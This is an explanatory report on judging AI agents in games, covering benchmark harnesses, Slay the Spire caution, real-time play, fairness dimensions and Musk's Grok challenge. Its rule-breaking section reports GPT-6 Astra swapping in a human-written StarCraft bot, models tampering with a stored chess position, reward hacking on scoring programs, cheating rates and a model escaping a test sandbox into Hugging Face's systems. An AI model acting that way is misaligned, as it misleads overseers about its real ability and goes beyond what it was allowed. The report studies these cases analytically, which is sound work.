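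About 500 members of the public tried the games first. For each level, ARC Prize set the human baseline at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. For example, if five people finished a level in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 80 actions, the baseline would be 30. An agent that finished in 15 actions would be twice as efficient as the baseline, whether it thought for a second or an hour before each action.

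This method suits slow models, and it is informative because a player who needs few actions has learned the game from little experience. But thinking can replace actions. An agent that works through ten possible moves in its notes and then makes one has used one action, while a person who tries all ten on the screen has used ten. People also had some reason to hurry, since they attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session and received $5 for each game they completed. The payment didn't reward them for saving actions, so part of a model's lead may come from people using more actions than they needed.

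ARC Prize's "Standard" harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private set of games were very different:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
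|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many actions per level. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

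The Provider Adapter gave Astra no extra information about the games, and ARC Prize says that the Standard harness already provides everything needed to solve them. Most of Astra's failures with the Standard harness must therefore have come from losing its earlier reasoning between moves, because the same model solved nearly everything when it kept that reasoning. Taken alone, the 17.5% score at low effort would wrongly suggest that Astra couldn't work out unfamiliar games.

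There is still a case for the lower scores, because deciding what to write down is part of solving a problem, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness. It now reports both results with labels. It also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and programs that predicted how patrols would move. People in the tests had no such tools, or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

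### Slay the Spire at its highest difficulty

Slay the Spire is a single-player card game with no time pressure. The player climbs through three acts of turn-based fights while adding cards to a deck, and each act ends with a boss. Difficulty rises in steps called Ascension levels, up to 20.

In October 2026, Scott Lowe and Sander Keemink published SpireBench, a test of 20 language models on the complete game at Ascension 20. Its main result, as summarised in *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026), is that the best models match the average human player but remain far behind experts. A Japanese news report from the same month, *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究* (Fujiwara, 2026), covers a paper, almost certainly this one, that tested models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 at the highest difficulty. It says the models struggled badly in the second half of the game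 and died because they put safety first.

Epoch AI, a research group, released its own test that month. Ou and Chen (2026) found in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that the best models won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six months earlier they had struggled to win at all. Chen and colleagues collect figures for the original game and its sequel, Slay the Spire 2, including figures for their own agent, AlphaDefect. The programmer 8e9f reports in *Amber Eye* on a program trained for the original game.

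| Player | Game and difficulty | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Best language models | Original, easiest | Up to 98% |
| Best language models | Original, hardest, with the optional final boss | Up to 20% |
| Amber Eye | Original, hardest, with the optional final boss | 90% |
| Best language models | Sequel, hardest | Up to 35% |
| AlphaDefect | Sequel, hardest | 62–80% |
| Players who upload their games | Sequel, hardest | 11–20% |
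| Top human players | Either game, hardest | At least 80% |

The rows come from different versions of the games and different harnesses, so small differences between them mean little. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) shows how much the software can matter. A program called Spire Mentor won 14.0% of its games at the sequel's highest difficulty in its developer's copy of the game, but only 8.8% in other researchers' copy. One likely reason, according to Chen and colleagues, is that the developer's copy still gave rewards after the first of the two final bosses. The gap between the language models and Amber Eye is much too large to be explained by such software differences.

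### How caution can lose a game late

Caution early in the game can cause a defeat much later. As Chen and colleagues explain, choices that improve short-term survival, such as taking more cards, often harm the run as a whole. The final bosses have so much health that the player needs a deck whose damage keeps growing during a fight, and such a deck may be weak at the start.

Suppose a cautious player survives each of the first two acts 95% of the time but beats the final boss only 10% of the time, while a bolder player survives each of those acts 80% of the time and beats the boss 50% of the time.

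| | Reaches the third act | Wins the game |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious player | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90% | 0.90 × 0.10 = 9% |
| Bolder player | 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% | 0.64 × 0.50 = 32% |

The cautious player looks better for two-thirds of the game. Its defeats come at the end, but the mistakes that caused them may have occurred dozens of decisions earlier.

However, late defeats alone do not prove that an agent is too cautious. AlphaDefect wins most of its games, yet between 47% and 68% of its losses, depending on the character, come in the two final boss fights. Chen and colleagues suspected its choice of cards and tried five ways of improving those choices during training for one character. None helped, and forcing the agent towards particular kinds of deck made it play worse. The final bosses are hard, so the losses of every kind of player tend to come there. To test whether caution was to blame,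 a researcher could give the language model's deck to an expert just before the final boss. If the expert also lost most of the time, the fault would lie in earlier choices.

Over-caution may also occur in other games. Takenaka (2026), in *最新AI「GPT-6 Astra」が『マインクラフト』でクリーパーの襲撃に遭い“トラウマ化*, reports an experiment by the testing company Vals AI in which Astra was doing well in Minecraft, a game of building and survival, until a monster attacked it. Astra then became passive and did little but grow potatoes. This is one anecdote, but it describes the same trade of long-term progress for immediate safety.

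### Poor reasoning or missing information?

The models were under no time pressure in Slay the Spire, so slow reactions cannot explain their losses. Missing information might explain them. The player can see which cards remain in the deck but not their order, and doesn't know which enemies lie ahead or how they will vary their attacks.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this hidden information matters to their own agent. They took 241 positions just before the final two fights, from games that AlphaDefect went on to lose in those fights, and drew new random outcomes for each. A solver that knew the outcomes in advance won both fights from 79% of the positions, compared with 41% for AlphaDefect, which did not know them. Part of the gap comes from the solver's search, but knowing the outcomes clearly would have saved many games.

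Human experts don't have that foresight either, and they win at least 80% of the time. Amber Eye also lacks it, because it has no access to the numbers that determine the game's random events. It won 90 of 100 games as the Ironclad, one of the game's characters. Ordinary hidden information therefore can't explain why the best language models won at most a fifth of their games at this level.

The harness may also have failed to pass on something the game shows to everyone. In AlphaDefect, for example, a packaging fault once erased the data the agent used to recognise cards and relics, which are items with permanent effects. The agent won 39% of its games (11 of 28) with the fault and 77% after the repair. To a spectator, the faulty version would have looked like a worse player. A language model's harness could have a similar fault. A high win rate at the easiest setting makes a severe fault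 unlikely but doesn't rule out a mild one.

It is easier to give a language model the rules it lacks than the foresight it lacks. *AgenticSTS* (2026) describes a harness that can look up records of the sequel's 576 cards, 293 relics and 115 monsters. Chen and colleagues report that a language model with this help won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty. That result alone doesn't show how much the records contributed, which would take a matching set of games played without them.

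The losses at the highest difficulty look mostly like failures of judgement, because a better player with the same information would have won many of those games. But Amber Eye learned from about 13.8 million practice games and examines up to 262,000 positions per move, while a language model usually relies on what it learned from text. Its bad choices may reflect a lack of practice rather than an inability to plan, and testing 20 models after their training has ended cannot show which is the cause.

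### When the game keeps running

Pan and colleagues directly tested how much pausing the game helps a model. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. Models receive a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal actions. In the live version, the game continues while the model chooses, and the previous command stays in effect.

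A correct move can become wrong before the model's response arrives. In one game of Snake, the snake moved every 667 ms. Turning left was safe when the model received the position, but the response took 824 ms. By then the snake had moved down, and the same turn led it into a deadly obstacle. A faster response would have prevented this, so it was not a reasoning failure.

Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol with Jev, a *decision model* that scores a list of options instead of writing out its reasoning. With the game paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types of game. With the game running, Jev scored about nine times as much:

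| Model | Kind | Average response time | Live score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StartLux 27B | Decision | 0.82 s | 16.62 |
| Jev | Decision | 0.52 s | 13.51 |
| StartLux 4B | Decision | 0.28 s | 12.22 |
| JevK5 4B | Decision | 0.25 s | 7.42 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | Language | 1.60 s | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Language | 7.72 s | 2.44 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | Language | 18.97 s | 1.51 |

A score of 100 means reaching a set target, such as passing 25 pipes in a game of flying between obstacles, and no model came close. The fastest model in the table scored less than half as much as the slowest decision model, so once response times were below one second, the quality of the choice seems to have mattered more than saving another half-second. GPT-6.1-sol ran at medium reasoning effort, and a lower setting might have given it a better live score.

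How much the delay hurt performance also depended on the game. Jev did worse live than paused in every type of game except the flying one, where the model can plan a series of wing flaps in advance. Pan and colleagues suggest this is why the delay mattered less there, though they did not test the explanation separately.

GPT-6.1-sol's slower reasoning still helped when it was done before the game. Pan and colleagues had the model study Jev's failures between attempts, try corrections in paused games and write Jev short instructions, for example to release the jump button before jumping again. After two rounds, Jev's average live score rose from 13.51 to 24.19. The score didn't rise when GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions from records of the failures alone, without practice by either model. The improvement depended on GPT-6.1-sol trying out its corrections and Jev testing the advice at its own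 speed.

### Charging a model for its thinking time

A live test also measures things unrelated to the model, such as a slow internet connection or a queue at the company's servers. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this.

One method is to stop the game while the model responds and then make up the lost time. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng et al., 2025), the simulator moves forward by the thinking time in seconds multiplied by the frame rate, rounded up. At 30 frames per second, a response of 18.97 seconds moves the game forward 570 frames. *OmniGameArena* (2026) uses a similar method but leaves out models whose measured times include queues and network delays, since those delays would otherwise count against them.

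*Realtime-Bench* (2026), which is a different test from RealtimeBench, measures a model's thinking time in tokens, or pieces of words, instead of seconds. Its "Token Clock" advances the game by a fixed amount for each token the model produces. If 100 tokens count as one second, a 1,900-token answer takes 19 seconds of game time on any computer. This makes results repeatable and gives an advantage to models that reason briefly. But a model's actual speed depends on the provider's hardware, so users may see faster or slower play than the Token Clock suggests.

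None of these methods makes up for how the models were trained. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) argues that language-model agents do badly even under mild time pressure because their training environments always paused until they responded, and proposes training them while the game runs. This resembles the case for training a delayed Melee agent from the start instead of slowing down a finished one. A low score in live play shows that today's model can't play at that speed, but a model trained in real time might have learned to give a quick, rough answer when an enemy is close and think longer in quiet moments.

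## Models that break the rules to win

On 2 October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was losing a StarCraft contest using a bot it had written. It downloaded a stronger bot by a human programmer and tried to use that instead, which the contest's organiser did not accept. DeepMind gave AlphaStar its fast interface, and Civilization's designers gave computer opponents their discounts, but Astra chose to use the stronger bot on its own.

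### The StarCraft contest of October 2026

The contest took place on StarSkirmish, a site where language models write programs to play StarCraft: Brood War, a 1998 expansion of StarCraft. Kotzer (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* that each model has an hour to write a C++ bot, which must play as Protoss on one of three maps. Because the bots do the playing, the slow responses that hurt language models in live games don't matter. Quick reactions aren't an unfair advantage either, since every player is a program.

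On 2 October, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 competed against each other and against Pluto, a human-written bot. Europa Press's *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) reports that the two models shared second place in the site's ranking. The site ranked them and a third model, GPT-6 Sol, clearly ahead of all other language models at writing StarCraft bots. But no model had yet written a bot that could outperform those of expert human programmers, so Astra's losses were not unusual.

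Astra had downloaded Stardust, a bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen created in 2020. StarSkirmish's creator, Kai McPheeters, identified Stardust as the top-rated StarCraft bot written by a person, according to *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026). McPheeters wrote on X, "I am rolling back GPT-6 Astra's code so its not contaminated". He restored Astra's own code and let Astra continue.

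Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026) reports that McPheeters noticed the swap quickly, but doesn't explain how. Kotzer and Spider's Web say Astra put Stardust into play, while Kicevski describes only an attempt. None of the three gives the result of any game Stardust played for Astra. Kotzer, Kicevski and Europa Press quote no comment from OpenAI.

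The esports journalist Rod Breslau, who was watching, wrote that Astra kept losing, "got frustrated" and cheated. The order of events fits his description but isn't evidence of frustration, because a model that looks for better code whenever its own code fails would have done the same.

A few hours after restoring the code, McPheeters said that Astra could now beat top-tier bots. According to Europa Press, only Pluto was left to beat. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes two further posts from 4 October, in which McPheeters asked whether Astra could avoid losing 1,000 games without a win and reported two hours later that it could not. The posts don't name the opponent, but it was probably Pluto. If the games were independent, a bot with a 0.5% chance of winning each one would lose all 1,000 less than 1% of the time.

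Astra therefore had two separate problems. It could not write a bot good enough to beat this opponent, and it tried to use someone else's instead. If McPheeters had left Stardust in place, any wins would have been evidence of Nielsen's skill at writing bots and hidden Astra's weakness.

### Tampering with a chess game

One contest can't show how often models do this. *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeatable chess experiment by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The researchers gave each model access to a computer's command line and a program for entering moves, and told it to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. A language model therefore had almost no chance of winning within the rules.

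Some models tampered with the game instead, for example by changing the stored position so that Stockfish appeared to be losing. Two models did this without any hint from the researchers, and MIT Technology Review reported the counts for both. They were *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

| Model | Games | Games with an attempt to tamper | Wins by tampering |
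|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 122 | 45 (37%) | 7 (6%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74 | 11 (15%) | 0 |

Time magazine reported a slightly lower rate for R1, 11%. Two models that did not reason in this way, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tampered only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

These rates describe specific versions of the models at the time they were tested. According to Time, o1-preview tampered more often in early trials, but the researchers left those trials out of the final figures because the rate later fell. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the research, thought OpenAI might have tightened the model's safeguards in the meantime. The newer models o1 and o3-mini did not tamper, but a later version of the paper lists o3, which was newer still, among the models that tampered without being given a hint. Tampering therefore did not consistently increase or decrease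 as OpenAI released better models.

### How good planning leads to conduct nobody wanted

Game-playing agents were winning in unwanted ways long before language models could write code. The best-known example is from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that Clark and Amodei, then at OpenAI, described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). Players normally try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing it, and the researchers trained an agent to maximise those points.

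The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race lasts three minutes and a perfect run hits all 45 targets on the course for 100 points each, or 4,500 points. If the three targets in the lagoon reappear every ten seconds, circling there earns 300 points 18 times, or 5,400. The agent has correctly identified the better way to score. A sharper picture of the course or more time to plan would not make it finish the race. A bonus of more than 900 points for finishing would, but the designers would have to know about the lagoon to set it.

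KataGo made a different kind of mistake with rings of stones, because it would have saved its stones if it had judged the position correctly. So one way to tell a misjudgement from a badly specified goal is to ask whether the agent would have acted differently if it had understood its situation better.

In the chess experiment, better understanding could even have made tampering more attractive. Seven of o1-preview's 45 attempts to tamper produced a win, or about 16%. If its chance of beating Stockfish fairly was 0.1%, tampering was about 160 times as likely to succeed. If all that matters is a recorded win, a model that judged its chances accurately had more reason to tamper than one that overestimated its chess, which might have kept playing. But if a win by tampering counts for nothing, even a 0.1% chance of winning fairly is worth more, and the same ability to plan leads to a fair game.

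The designers could also lock the stored position so that the model cannot change it. That would stop the false wins but would not change what the model tries to do. A model that still looks for ways to break the rules would remain a problem anywhere the designers had forgotten to add a lock.

A plan to break the rules can show competent planning and still be a bad plan. All of R1's attempts failed. Astra's swap was also a poor plan if Astra knew that people were watching, since they were likely to recognise Stardust, one of the best-known bots in the game. If nobody had noticed, the swap might have worked against Pluto, since McPheeters identified Stardust as the top-rated human-written bot.

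The boat in CoastRunners had only a score to learn from, and circling in a lagoon broke no rule of the game. The chess models and Astra, however, received their tasks in words, and they had learned from vast amounts of text how people play chess and what people expect of a contest. Their designers had left gaps too, but these models had much more information for working out what people meant.

### Is "cheating" the right word?

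The StarCraft swap set off a debate over whether Astra had cheated, solved a problem or pursued its objective in an unexpected way, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026). Those who object to the word "cheating" can point out that Bondarenko and colleagues told their chess-playing models to win, gave them a command line and left the stored game where they could change it. Time quotes o1-preview's written reasoning that its task was to beat the engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". On this view, the model followed instructions that the researchers had got wrong.

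A model given a command line and an unbeatable opponent might also reasonably mistake the chess game for a hacking test. Developers often test whether models can break into computer systems, and in those tests a clever way round an obstacle is the right answer. Even in a hacking test, though, permission to attack a practice target does not extend to an outside company. Kicevski recalls that in July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from the environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for a solution.

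The objection is fairly weak for chess. The rules allow only legal moves, and someone who asks for a win at chess does not have to repeat them. Changing the stored position therefore breaks the rules even if the prompt does not forbid it. The remark by o1-preview also suggests that it could tell a fair win from an unfair one, although a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect why it acted.

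The StarCraft case is less certain because the rules of StarCraft don't cover who wrote a bot, so only the organiser's instructions could forbid the swap. Kicevski writes that the task was to build a bot, not to import a finished one, but doesn't quote the instructions that Astra received. McPheeters's decision to roll back the code shows what he had intended, but he may not have told Astra.

Borrowing code is also normal among people who write StarCraft bots. Nielsen's earlier bot, Locutus, began as a modified copy of Steamhammer, which itself began as a modified copy of UAlbertaBot. If the instructions asked only for the strongest possible bot, Astra might have treated downloading one as an ordinary shortcut. But the contest is meant to rank models by how well they can write a bot in an hour, and it can't do that if they can enter someone else's program. Astra probably had enough information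 to work this out, so "rule-breaking" is a fair description for now.

The exact instructions and a full log of Astra's actions would be the best evidence. If the instructions banned outside code, the swap broke a stated rule. If they allowed public code without specifying how much, the organiser shares the blame. The log might show whether Astra openly recorded the switch to Stardust or presented the new bot as its own work. Hiding the switch would suggest that Astra expected the organiser to object.

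McPheeters could also repeat the contest with one added sentence that forbids downloading other bots. If Astra then stopped, its earlier conduct would look like a misunderstanding, or at least something that clear instructions can prevent. If it kept downloading them, unclear wording would no longer explain its behavior. He would need to run each version many times, because a model that downloads a bot in one run out of ten usually won't do so in any single rerun.

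Evidence from other tasks suggests that misunderstanding is not always the explanation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models exploited faults in its scoring. When METR asked the models about such behaviour, they showed that they knew it went against the user's intentions. Their answers don't prove that they had this in mind during the task, but they make simple ignorance a less likely cause.

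### How often models cheat on agent tasks

METR's results also show that how often a model cheats depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a larger and more varied set. METR thought this was probably because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the first set. How honest a model looks can therefore depend on how easy the designers have made it to cheat.

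Gray Swan, an AI security company, gives more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), a public record of its own safety tests. The figures cover 25 scenarios in which AI agents do tasks, not games, so they don't show how often a model would cheat at chess or StarCraft.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
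| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so unclear instructions alone can't easily explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, where one model broke the rules nearly 80 times as often as the other. They might explain only why a scenario leads models in general to break the rules. The two Google models also differ greatly, so one model's rate can be a poor guide to another's, even within the same company.

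OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, after the model that downloaded Stardust. Astra's low cheating rate is encouraging, but an average can hide frequent cheating in one scenario. If a test runs 25 scenarios equally often, a model that cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the others will also average 0.8%. Someone who used that model for a task like that one scenario would see it cheat one time in five.

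Even a model that rarely cheats is likely to do so eventually if people use it often. If it has a 0.8% chance of cheating in each run, independent of the others, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 runs is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Even at this low rate, the organiser of a long contest would have to check where each winning program came from.

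## Telling the causes apart: classifications and tests

A contest organiser can catch a swapped bot by checking where its code came from. It is harder to find out why an agent that kept to the rules won or lost, because it may differ from its human opponent in many ways at once. Canaan and colleagues sort these differences into seven dimensions of fairness, which make a useful checklist before testing.

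### Seven dimensions of fairness

| Dimension | What it compares | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each player can observe | OpenAI Five received the exact health of every visible unit, while a person has to click on each one |
| Output | How each player acts and communicates, and how quickly and precisely | AlphaStar could not misclick |
| Experience | How long each player has played this game and similar ones | OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 |
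| Knowledge | What each player has received from others, such as tables of good moves | Deep Blue had a database of openings and endgames |
| Compute | How much computing power each player has | KataGo can examine millions of positions before a move |
| Psychological | How far fear, joy or tiredness affects each player | Kasparov needed rest, and Deep Blue did not |
| Common-sense | What each player knows about the world outside the game | A person expects a bomb to break a cracked wall |

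Equal input is hard to arrange. Even when an agent plays from the same pixels as a person, it can measure exactly whether an enemy is within range of a spell, while the person has to judge by eye. The human eye also has a blind spot and sees less detail away from the centre of its gaze.

Unlike experience, knowledge comes from work that somebody else has done. IBM had prepared Deep Blue most thoroughly for the openings it expected Kasparov to play, but none of that preparation came up in the 1997 match. Kasparov argued that he should have been able to see the program's earlier games. Canaan and colleagues ask whether a fair match would also give the human player a summary of the program's favourite openings, or even its source code.

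Compute has no agreed unit. Electrical power is hard to compare because nobody can easily tell how much of a person's energy goes into the game and how much into staying alive. Counting the positions each side examines heavily favours the computer. Cost matters most to an employer who might replace people with the program, since a superhuman agent is of little use if it costs several times as much as a person.

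The common-sense dimension usually favours people. Someone playing an unfamiliar game will guess that they should collect a coin, attack a spider and avoid a fire. When Canaan and colleagues wrote in 2019, giving an agent this kind of knowledge was an unsolved problem. Language models have since narrowed the gap, because their training text covers a great deal about the world and games. That knowledge can also mislead them, as it did when Gemini searched Pokémon Blue for an item from a later remake.

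### Does a fair contest need an artificial human?

Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair contest is possible only against a system "essentially equivalent to a flesh and blood human". The agent would need something like human eyes and hands to have equal input and output. It would need a human-like history, including school, to have equal experience and common sense, and it would have to get tired and nervous to be psychologically equal.

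The conclusion follows if complete fairness means equality in all seven dimensions. But Canaan and colleagues also describe a more ordinary idea of fairness, in which a contest is unfair when circumstances *that should not affect the game* substantially favour one side. By that standard, many differences don't matter, such as AlphaGo's need for a person to place its stones.

Two people are never equal in all seven dimensions either. One has practised longer, knows more openings or copes better with pressure. If fairness required complete equality, no two people could play a fair game of chess. The argument therefore shows that complete equality is unattainable, but not that every contest between a person and a program is unfair.

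Trying to equalise everything also leads to absurd results. Organisers could let the person use whatever the program has, starting with a book of openings and a spare board for trying out moves. Eventually they would have to give the person a copy of the program, which would then be playing itself. Organisers could instead ban any technique that looks like mere calculation, but then no program's win would ever count, because a person could in principle carry out any program's steps by following written instructions.

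Organisers have to choose a point between these extremes, and the choice depends on what the game is for. Canaan and colleagues cite rules that Peter Stone and other researchers proposed for football matches between robots and people. Under these rules, the robots could not run much faster than a person and could communicate only through sounds that people could hear. Stone's group wanted to preserve "the essence of the game", so that if the robots won, most people would agree that they had won at football. This standard is vague, but people who play a particular game can judge whether a match meets it.

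Canaan and colleagues make a stronger case that winning one game doesn't show human-level intelligence. People expect the best Go player in the world to be able to handle a different board size, lose on purpose if asked, and play at least passable chess. Most game-playing programs of the time could do none of this without further training. This objection would hold even if the original match had been perfectly fair.

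### Elon Musk's Grok 5 challenge

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed on X that Grok 5, a model his company xAI was developing, play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. League of Legends is a five-a-side game much like Dota 2. GameRevolution reports that Musk would limit Grok to watching the monitor through a camera, seeing no more than a person with 20/20 vision would, and to "reaction latency and click rate no faster than human".

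The Korean team T1, which had won the last three world championships, accepted. Its best-known player is Lee Sang-hyeok, who plays as Faker. According to Sheep Esports (2025), most observers considered T1 strong favourites under these conditions.

Musk's terms cover input and output only partly, and the other five dimensions not at all. The camera would prevent Grok from reading hidden positions from the game's memory or receiving exact lists of every unit's health. But 20/20 vision describes how sharply a person sees what they are looking at. If the camera is equally sharp across the whole screen, Grok can read a fight and the small map in the corner at once, while Faker has to look from one to the other.

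The speed limit depends on whether Musk meant an average person or a professional player. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) describes the limit as average human ability, while IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* describes it as that of a professional. Musk specified neither in his post. The difference is considerable, since regular League players clicked about 45 ms sooner than other participants in the study by Szabo and colleagues, and professionals are probably faster still.

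Even a speed limit of "as fast as Faker" would be ambiguous. *Fakerの「7秒で20回カメラ切り替え」動画が話題に* (飯田, 2026) describes a video of Faker switching the game's view 20 times in seven seconds, almost three times a second. A limit based on an average person would forbid this. But if the organisers allowed this peak rate for the whole match, an agent could keep it up for half an hour and switch more than 5,000 times. A better limit would match how often a professional reaches each speed, and in what situations.

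A cap on clicks also doesn't limit their accuracy, so Grok could click at an ordinary pace and still hit a moving target every time. Nor do the terms cover communication within the team. Five copies of Grok that exchanged data directly would avoid two problems that professional players have when they coordinate by voice. 第一财经's *AI渗透电竞* (2026), a Chinese business news report, describes both. Ludwig Wåhlberg, a former Dota 2 professional, told the outlet that players under sudden stress start saying meaningless or even false things. The esports club Team Liquid found that three Korean players on its League team sometimes switched to Korean at tense moments, and their teammates could not fully follow them.

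According to Ngo (2025), in *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, Musk also wrote that xAI had designed the model to learn any game from its instructions and by trial and error. This describes the model's design and isn't one of the two conditions, so it doesn't limit how much the model can practise beforehand. xAI had apparently been preparing for League. Outlook Respawn's *Musk Pulled Engineers Off Projects to Fix Grok's Gaming Knowledge* summarises a Business Insider investigation from February 2026, which found that xAI had devoted one of its "war rooms" to getting Grok to Challenger, the game's highest rank. Musk's terms would allow such practice, but a win after months of it would be much weaker evidence that Grok can play any game from its instructions.

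The terms don't specify whether Grok could consult stored notes or study T1's published matches, or whether T1 could study Grok's, and they set no limit on computing power. Grok would have the advantage on the psychological dimension whatever the organisers did. T1 would probably have the advantage in common sense, though a smaller one than it would have had against an agent like OpenAI Five, which had learned only Dota 2.

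The match has apparently not taken place. In November 2025, Financial News expected xAI to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 (*Faker, Let’s Compete*, 2025). IBTimes Australia reported in April that nobody had confirmed a date for the match, and according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), xAI had still not released the model by 7 December. xAI could have tested an unreleased version against professionals in private, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, but it has published no such games.

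If the match goes ahead on these terms, Grok could not win by seeing through the fog of war, and probably not by speed, but it could still win through perfect aim or silent coordination. A loss would be just as hard to interpret, because Grok might choose good plans but misread the monitor.

### Signs, tests and remedies

The seven dimensions describe how the players differ, but not which difference decided a game. For that, an investigator needs evidence about the cause.

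| Cause | Typical sign | Test that reveals it | Remedy | What it implies about ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged information | The agent acts on things it has not scouted | Change only what the agent should not be able to see | Filter the data before the agent receives it | Wins overstate its ability to scout, remember and guess |
| Superhuman execution | It wins fights that its plan should lose | Limit its speed, precision or attention | Keep the limit and retrain the agent | Its control is excellent, but wins are weak evidence of planning |
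| Reasoning failure | It repeats a mistake despite having the facts and enough time | Search for exploits and replay the position | Correct the judgement, often with more varied training | Its average results overstate how it will do against a prepared opponent |
| Rule-breaking | The result doesn't match the quality of the play | Inspect logs, files and the stored game | Void the result, clarify the rules and block the method | The win is not evidence of skill at the game |

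The signs are only clues to the cause. A lucky guess can look like access to hidden information, and a program that repeats a mistake may lack a fact that spectators assume it has. The remedies also fail if the diagnosis is wrong. When KataGo was given more time, it made fewer mistakes with rings of stones, but its underlying estimate was still wrong.

The test for privileged information is simple if the investigator can save and restart a game. Suppose two saved positions are identical except that an enemy army is hidden north of the agent's base in one and south of it in the other. The agent plays 100 games from each. If it can't see the army, it should send its first scout north about equally often from both positions, say 52 times and 49 times. If it scouts north in 90 games when the army is north and in 12 when the army is south, it is receiving the information somehow. An agent that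 pauses before scouting to look honest could fool an opponent, but it would still fail this test.

### Removing one advantage at a time

MaNa's win over AlphaStar was hard to interpret because several conditions had changed at the same time. A handicap test avoids this problem if the investigator changes one part of the interface at a time.

Let *W*₁ be the agent's win rate with the advantage and *W*₀ its win rate without it. The effect of the advantage is

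Δ = *W*₁ − *W*₀.

In the first section's invented example, superhuman execution raised the win rate from 38% to 81%, so Δ is 43 percentage points. Chance makes any measured value uncertain. If the investigator plays *n* separate games under each condition, the standard error of Δ is

√[(*W*₁(1 − *W*₁) + *W*₀(1 − *W*₀)) / *n*].

With 100 games each, the standard error is 6.2 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way. With ten games each, the margin would be about 38 points, and the test would barely show that speed mattered.

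Δ is also misleading when two advantages interact. Here are two more invented agents, each with privileged information and superhuman execution:

| Advantages the agent keeps | Win rate of agent A | Win rate of agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 90% |
| Privileged information only | 85% | 45% |
| Superhuman execution only | 85% | 45% |
| Neither | 40% | 40% |

Agent A loses only 5 points when either advantage is removed, but 50 when both are, because each advantage makes up for the loss of the other. For example, an agent can survive an ambush either by knowing about it beforehand or by reacting instantly. Designers who remove only one advantage at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters much.

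Agent B loses 45 points without either one of its advantages. Without both, it loses only 50, less than the 90 that the two separate effects add up to. It needs the two together, perhaps because it wins by shooting opponents the instant they come round a corner, which requires knowing they are coming and aiming perfectly.

The interaction is the win rate with both advantages, minus the two win rates with one advantage, plus the win rate with neither. For agent A it is 90 − 85 − 85 + 40 = −40 points, and for agent B it is 90 − 45 − 45 + 40 = +40. The investigator can add the separate effects only when the interaction is close to zero. Five advantages would give 32 combinations, which may be too many to test. The investigator can instead remove each advantage alone and then all of them together, and test further combinations if the effect of removing all of them differs greatly from the sum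 of the separate effects.

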